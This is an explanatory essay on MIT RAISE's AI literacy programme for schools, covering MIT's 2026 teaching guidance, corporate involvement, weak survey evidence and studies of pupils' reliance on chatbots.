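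The order does not require audits of AI used in schools or make grants depend on keeping teachers. A month before it was issued, Trump had told the education secretary to start closing the Department of Education, to which the brief would have given much of this work. The brief may not have influenced the order, since many other groups were also asking for AI education.

### What had changed by August 2026

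In August 2026, Day of AI launched a grade-by-grade curriculum that is more specific about how pupils should work. Day of AI says the curriculum emphasises independent critical thinking, "human-led drafting, and oral verification of mastery". It also includes units on mandatory fact-checking of AI-generated content.

Human-led drafting means that the pupil, not the program, is in charge of writing the text. This principle is firmer than the Maryland ninth-grader's list of permitted uses, but it does not settle whether a pupil may start from an AI outline. Oral verification means that pupils show in conversation that they understand the work. A teacher might ask why an essay blames one cause of a war more than another. A pupil who wrote the essay can usually answer, unlike many who copied it. The teacher learns something useful either way, without using a detector.

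Talking to each pupil in a class of 30 for five minutes takes two and a half hours, and many high school teachers have several classes. Fact-checking takes less of teachers' time because pupils do it themselves.

The new curriculum also varies with pupils' age, whereas "ChatGPT in School" had one set of lessons for ten grades. Up to fourth grade, children play games about patterns and learn to tell natural objects from artificial ones. In grades five to eight they study data, predictions, bias and privacy, and in high school they study ethics, identity, careers and how society should make decisions about AI. Other additions go beyond homework to cover deepfake harassment, environmental effects and pupils' rights when software profiles them.

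### Advice to MIT's own instructors

Breazeal also helped write advice for a university that month, as one of 18 members of an MIT committee on AI in teaching. Klopfer co-chaired the committee, and DiPaola was also a member. Its report (MIT, 2026) gives the members' joint view. They relied largely on surveys and listening sessions at MIT and interviewed no K-12 pupils.

The committee recommended against a single rule for the whole university. Each course should have its own clear, prominently posted policy on generative AI, with a reason tied to what the course is meant to teach. The sample policies range from required use to strict prohibition. An instructor who forbids AI should explain how it would stop students from learning the fundamentals, not just call it cheating. The committee thought students who understood the reason were more likely to develop good habits. MIT's *AI use policy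 and resources for instructors* (2026) passed this advice to teaching staff on 25 August, the day MIT's president released the report. Kornbluth (2026), in *AI and education*, called the opportunities and risks of generative AI a watershed for all of higher education.

The committee reached the same conclusion about detectors as the 2024 brief but gave better reasons. Detectors can be reasonably accurate on text written entirely by AI, but they are unlikely to catch a student who used AI for an outline or to edit one section. They may also mistake the writing of non-native English speakers or neurodivergent students for AI text. Students can also use "humanizer" programs to remove the signs that detectors rely on. And policing students damages their trust in their teachers. More accurate detectors would solve some of these problems but not the loss of trust, so the advice does not depend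 on today's error rates.

The committee preferred oral exams, portfolios of work from a whole semester, and homework followed by a conversation in class. It warned against simply giving more weight to timed exams, which would reduce the incentive to do the long, difficult assignments that build much of students' understanding. It accepted that its alternatives would need more teaching assistants and class time, and perhaps smaller classes. An ordinary high school will find these harder to provide than a rich university.

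The committee strongly recommended that instructors who use AI for course content, grading or feedback tell their students. Students had complained of a double standard when teachers restricted AI but used it for their own slides and grading. The 2024 brief had presented automated grading mainly as a way to save teachers time. By 2026 MIT was reporting that many students resented getting feedback only from a machine after spending their own time on the work, and it suggested letting them use the AI grader before handing work in.

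### Google and Amazon

RAISE teaches people to think critically about AI while working with companies that sell it. The clearest example is Google's part in the teachers' course, although the text of MIT RAISE's course description doesn't name Google. In "Intro to Voice AI", a one- to two-hour high school lesson, students program new functions for Amazon's Alexa, one of the products that Breazeal has said present themselves as a social "other".

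Neither case shows that a company changed what RAISE teaches. Pupils who program Alexa may well find it less mysterious, which is what Breazeal wants. Hollands and Breazeal note that teachers may freely adapt and redistribute the Day of AI materials, so a school can drop the Alexa lesson. But Google benefits when teachers take up generative AI, and it has no obvious interest in a course that spends much time on when to avoid it. Breazeal and her co-authors rejected audits by sellers because of the conflict of interest. A similar but weaker conflict exists when a seller helps to train the people who will choose and use its products.

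RAISE has apparently not replied to this concern in public. The MIT committee, a separate body, wrote more generally that corporations "aggressively push their AI products" in education, including on MIT's campus. It urged MIT not to commit to any one company's products, and to create its own training rather than adopt generic outside courses. MIT can do this because it has the experts and already runs a platform, Parley, that gives its members access to models from several companies. Most school districts have neither, so a free course from Google and MIT is hard for them to turn down.

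## How AI literacy is meant to work and what the evidence shows

Breazeal's central proposal is AI literacy, which means teaching pupils enough about AI that they use it carefully on their own. She proposes this because classroom rules cover only the work that teachers see, and pupils do much of their homework unsupervised.

### Two definitions and three levels

Two texts that Breazeal co-wrote in 2024 define AI literacy differently. Hollands and Breazeal, writing for science teachers, define it as the ability to understand AI's role in our lives, evaluate its pros and cons, and use it productively. Four months later, DiPaola and colleagues defined it to include teaching students how AI works, what its drawbacks and possibilities are, how to create with it, and the "appropriate and productive use of AI".

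The second definition puts more emphasis on use, and judging AI's good and bad sides is one item on a longer list. For a pupil with an essay to write, the most important decision may be whether to use AI at all. Neither definition explicitly includes deciding not to use it, although "appropriate" use could cover that.

In a 2025 talk, Breazeal described three levels of AI literacy: know and understand, use and apply, and evaluate and create. With a chatbot, for example, a pupil might first learn that it predicts likely text, then use it for help with a history project, and later find weak points in its answers or build a chatbot. Many pupils have started at the second level. A Taiwanese partner of Day of AI found that over 90% of the students and teachers it surveyed had used AI tools, according to MIT RAISE's *2025 Impact Report* (2025), but fewer than a quarter of the students and 12% of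 the teachers were confident that they understood how AI works.

Breazeal wants every pupil to learn AI literacy, including those who never take computer science. "The AI genie is out of the bottle," she told Education Week in 2023, as quoted by MIT News. She called AI "the machine under everything". DiPaola and colleagues proposed spreading the teaching across existing subjects, so that art classes might discuss when to use generative AI and civics classes might discuss its effects on society. That would reach pupils who avoid computing, but many more teachers would need training.

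Breazeal said in August 2026 that the goal was not to teach children to rely on AI, so the genie remark was not an argument for simply getting pupils to use it more. A month later, Jeffrey Riley, who runs Day of AI, gave specific examples of what they should learn. "Kids need to know about voice clones and deepfakes and plagiarism," he told the radio station WBUR, as MIT News reported.

### From making things to using AI carefully

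The teaching method goes back to Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who in the 1960s helped create Logo, a programming language for children. Papert thought children learn especially well when they build something they care about and can show to other people. A child whose program draws a crooked house can see that something is wrong and try to work out why.

The MIT Media Lab later created Scratch, in which children build programs by joining blocks on a screen. Breazeal told Pioneers of AI that her team made similar block languages that included up-to-date AI, so children could learn about AI "through making things with AI".

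A teacher in North Carolina described to Hollands and Breazeal how this can work. Pupils had to design something to help people with disabilities, using Teachable Machine, a tool that learns from examples how to sort pictures. One boy realised that colour-blind shoppers might have trouble choosing ripe fruit. He and the teacher found pictures of underripe, ripe and overripe Red Delicious apples, and he trained the program on them. When it sorted new pictures well, he jumped out of his chair. A pupil who does this learns that the program depends on its examples, and might guess that it would sort green apples badly.

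The project is also an example of computational action, which Breazeal hopes will make children less afraid of the future. She thinks such work gives them agency, the sense that they can influence what happens.

Breazeal's reasoning, pieced together from her interviews and papers, is roughly that pupils who build an AI system find out how it learns and where it fails, and see that people made the choices behind it and could have made others. On this account, they then feel able to question AI products and so use them more carefully.

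Hollands and Breazeal illustrate the need for agency with a story about students in Ohio who stopped a teacher in the hallway because My AI, Snapchat's new chatbot, had spooked them. One of them had taken a picture in a classroom, and the chatbot asked what was on the wall and commented that she seemed to be with friends. The students found this intrusive, were angry that they could not remove the feature, and wanted to know how it worked. Their teacher looked for lessons that might make them feel less powerless and found Day of AI.

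Learning how software recognises objects in a picture could make My AI less eerie. But the students still couldn't have removed it, because Snapchat's owner had made that decision for them, so they were partly right to feel powerless. A lesson that makes pupils feel more in control helps them only if they can act on that feeling, such as by changing their settings, leaving the app or campaigning for a rule.

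It is also uncertain whether building AI teaches pupils to use chatbots carefully. The boy with the apples had helped choose the training pictures, and he could see at a glance when the program was wrong. Pupils who use ChatGPT have not seen its training text, and they often can't recognise a mistake because they don't already know the answer to their question.

### What teachers reported

The most complete evidence from RAISE itself is a survey that Hollands and Breazeal published in 2024. Of the more than 7,500 people who registered for the Day of AI lessons in 2022–23, 265 answered an online questionnaire. Of these respondents, 190 had taught the lessons, to about 12,000 pupils in total, and 17 of the 190 also gave interviews.

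The respondents rated their own knowledge of AI and their optimism about its benefits to society, before and after using the lessons. Those who had taught pupils also rated their pupils' knowledge and optimism before and after. MIT RAISE's *2023 Impact Report* (2023) gives separate ratings for "ChatGPT in School", and the 2025 report adds a later survey of American teachers.

| Ratings | Scale | Knowledge, before and after | Optimism, before and after |
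|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents themselves, 2022–23 | 0–10 | 3.8 → 6.0 | 5.6 → 7.1 |
| Pupils, all lessons, 2022–23 | 0–10 | 2.4 → 4.3 | 5.0 → 6.7 |
| Pupils, "ChatGPT in School" (32 ratings) | 0–10 | 2.8 → 4.6 | 5.0 → 6.8 |
| Pupils, US survey, 2025 | Out of 5 | 2.0 → 3.65 | 2.68 → 3.81 |

The lessons seem to have taught some things better than others. Over 70% of the teachers in the 2022–23 survey said the lessons had helped pupils at least to some extent to understand how AI works, how people use it and how it could benefit society. Only 50% to 65% said the same about the dangers of AI, bias and privacy, which a programme meant to teach pupils to question AI should have taught better. Lack of time may be part of the reason, because teachers most often changed the lessons by cutting, condensing or modifying material to fit the hours available or to avoid difficult content.

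Hollands and Breazeal thought perhaps the most critical finding was that people became more confident that they could help shape AI. Of the teachers, 61% said their pupils felt they could contribute to AI's future at least to some extent, and 77% said this feeling had grown as pupils learned more. One teacher wrote that pupils had realised they could become "creators of this technology and not just passive users of it".

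In the 2025 American survey, 92% of teachers rated the curriculum good or excellent, and 81% had used it in regular class time. MIT RAISE also reported on a national programme in Colombia, where its team and local trainers held 34 workshops and reached more than 3,600 teachers. The teachers' ratings of their own readiness to teach AI rose from 2.67 to 3.95 out of 5. Afterwards, more than half had introduced AI topics to their pupils, and 39% reported using large language models in their lessons. These last two figures are more informative than the readiness scores because they describe what teachers did, though they are also self-reported.

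### Why these figures are weak evidence

Only about 3.5% of the people who registered in 2022–23 answered the survey, and teachers who enjoyed or finished the lessons were probably more likely to reply. Respondents also seem to have given both their "before" and "after" ratings in one questionnaire after the lessons. A teacher who has just spent several hours on a subject may well underestimate how much the class knew beforehand.

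There was no comparison group either, which is a serious problem for that school year in particular because ChatGPT came out during it and AI was in the news for months afterwards. Many pupils would have learned something about AI without Day of AI.

"ChatGPT in School" was one of 12 curricula, so most of the ratings are weak evidence about chatbots. Breazeal was also evaluating her own initiative's lessons, although Hollands runs an independent research organisation. MIT RAISE openly acknowledged much of this, calling the study "purely descriptive and self-reported" and suggesting that later studies test pupils on AI concepts before and after the lessons. The results it published for 2025 were again ratings, and it did not say how many people responded. They come from a teacher survey but are worded as pupils' descriptions of themselves, so it is unclear who gave them.

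The figures for how many pupils Day of AI has reached need similar caution. RAISE put the total at over 500,000 in 2023 and more than 2 million in 2025, and Day of AI gave over 4 million in August 2026. The American branch alone aims to train 20,000 teachers and reach a million students, according to CSTA. But the 2023 figure was based on what teachers entered when they registered. The 190 teachers in the survey taught about 63 pupils each, and at that rate the 7,500 registrants would have reached only about 474,000 even if all of them had taught the lessons. Over a quarter of survey respondents had not. The programme has clearly grown a great deal, but these figures are a better measure of interest than of pupils taught.

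### Tests of pupils themselves

Other researchers have tested how pupils use a chatbot after a short lesson, with mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned Estonian students in their last years of school to two groups. One group read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. Both groups then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong half the time.

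Students followed the wrong advice in 52.1% of cases. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it made them more likely to ignore correct advice. They seem to have learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes but not how to spot them, so they became more suspicious in general. This is awkward for Breazeal because the text covered much of what she wants pupils to know.

A French study had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models work and fail. Pupils also practised predicting whether a question would get a good answer, checking the answer and asking again.

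Two days later all 116 solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question to type in. Half of these questions left out important information, which the researchers did not tell the pupils. The main results were:

| | Workshop group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor suggested question | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good suggested question | 74.4% | 79.2% |
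| Asked a follow-up after using a poor question | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The difference in follow-up questions is large. The workshop group was also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and its final answers were modestly better. The result for accepting suggested questions is less clear. The gap between the groups was larger for poor questions, as one would hope, but the statistical test could not rule out that the workshop had simply made pupils more likely to reject any suggestion.

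Clerc and colleagues could not assign pupils at random, because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Two days is a short time. Because pupils had the chatbot throughout, the study does not show that they learned more science. It also did not test whether pupils could check facts in other sources or decide not to use AI at all.

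Practice may explain why the workshop worked better than the text, which would support Breazeal's belief in active learning. But the two studies also differed in the pupils' ages, the tasks and what the researchers measured. The French pupils practised using a chatbot but did not build any AI, so their results are little evidence for or against Papert's method. No good study has yet tested whether making an AI app leads pupils to use ChatGPT more carefully.

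Some research measures other skills. *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025) studied how well 111 secondary pupils in East Asia wrote instructions for a chatbot and how confident they felt about using AI to learn. Both are useful to know, but a pupil who writes excellent instructions can still believe a wrong answer.

### Whether optimism helps

RAISE treats pupils' rising optimism as good news. That makes sense for children who start out frightened, since fear can put them off learning about AI or trying to change it. But Hollands and Breazeal report that the lessons' focus on ethical use also eased respondents' concerns about misuse. Teaching pupils about responsible AI does not change how companies behave, so some of that reassurance may be unjustified.

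Clerc and colleagues describe an earlier French study that gives a more specific reason for doubt. Middle-school pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling good questions for ChatGPT from poor ones. This was a correlation, and optimism about AI's benefits to society is not the same as trust in a particular answer. Still, it suggests that being optimistic about AI doesn't show that pupils have learned to question it.

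Pupils' self-reports are not much help either, since in the 2026 study what pupils said about their views of AI and their own thinking habits did not reliably predict how carefully they used the chatbot. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which AI-literate users of ChatGPT overestimated their performance more than novices did. Higher self-ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether lessons work, although the study doesn't prove that lessons cause overconfidence.

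### Reich's objection and a reply

Justin Reich, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on generative AI with Breazeal, thinks schools may be about to repeat an old mistake. In 2003, he began teaching high school history students to search the web. Experts at the time advised students to look closely at a website for signs of credibility, such as citations and an "about" page. Teachers handed out checklists like the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose) and told students to trust .org addresses over .com ones.

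The advice did not work, though schools had spent nearly two decades teaching it to millions of pupils. Reich recounts in *What past education technology failures can teach us* that the first peer-reviewed article to show an effective method appeared only in 2019. Novices who used the usual techniques did very poorly at sorting true from false. Experts quickly left the page to see what other sources said about it, a method called lateral reading.

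Reich thinks the evidence behind today's AI literacy frameworks and classroom uses of AI is about as thin as the evidence for the CRAAP test once was. He expects good evidence to take a decade or more. The guidebook for schools that his group published in 2025 is therefore modest. MIT SHASS's *Helping K-12 schools navigate the complex world of AI* reported that the group compared the task to writing "a guidebook of aviation in 1905".

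Reich's objection fits RAISE's programme fairly well, though he does not single out RAISE. Day of AI has spread to millions of pupils on the basis of teachers' ratings, but the CRAAP test might have earned good ratings too. Some of the programme's advice is already out of date, such as the contrast between search engines and chatbots that gave no sources.

The usual reply is that schools can't just wait. MIT RAISE's *What does it mean to build AI literacy and use it responsibly* reports that a student at a RAISE summit pointed out that when people don't know how to drive, we teach them rather than ban driving. The comparison makes AI literacy sound a little more developed than it is, because driving instructors know what a competent driver does, and learners have to pass a test before they drive alone.

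Reich accepts that schools have to do something. On his podcast, he debated the timing with Maureen Russo Rodriguez, a Massachusetts teacher who co-founded a network of over 900 educators and thinks teachers should start learning about AI now. RAISE helped pay for the interview, which discussed whether RAISE's own main activity is premature. The credits of TeachLab's *What We Talk About When We Talk About AI Literacy* (2026) thank Klopfer and Breazeal.

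A better reply for Breazeal comes from the history of web literacy. The early lessons failed because the method was wrong, and researchers found a better one, lateral reading, by watching experts and then testing it on pupils. In a study in the public schools of Lincoln, Nebraska, pupils whose regular teachers taught lateral reading nearly doubled their ability to make wise choices compared with pupils in ordinary classes, according to a member of the research team writing in Education Week (2023). Lateral reading also suits chatbots, since pupils can check an answer against other sources even when they cannot see how the model produced it.

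On this view, Breazeal is right to teach AI literacy now, provided that RAISE and Day of AI test the lessons and drop what doesn't work. DiPaola and colleagues asked the federal government to help create assessment tools for AI literacy, and the August 2026 curriculum includes assessments for teachers to use. Reich recommends comparing pupils' new work with similar work from 2022, a check that any school can make.

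Day of AI has enough schools to run a much stronger test. It could randomly assign half of a group of volunteer classes to take the lessons in autumn and the other half in spring. In between, researchers would give every pupil the same chatbot answers, some of them wrong, and count how many errors each group caught and how many correct answers it rejected.
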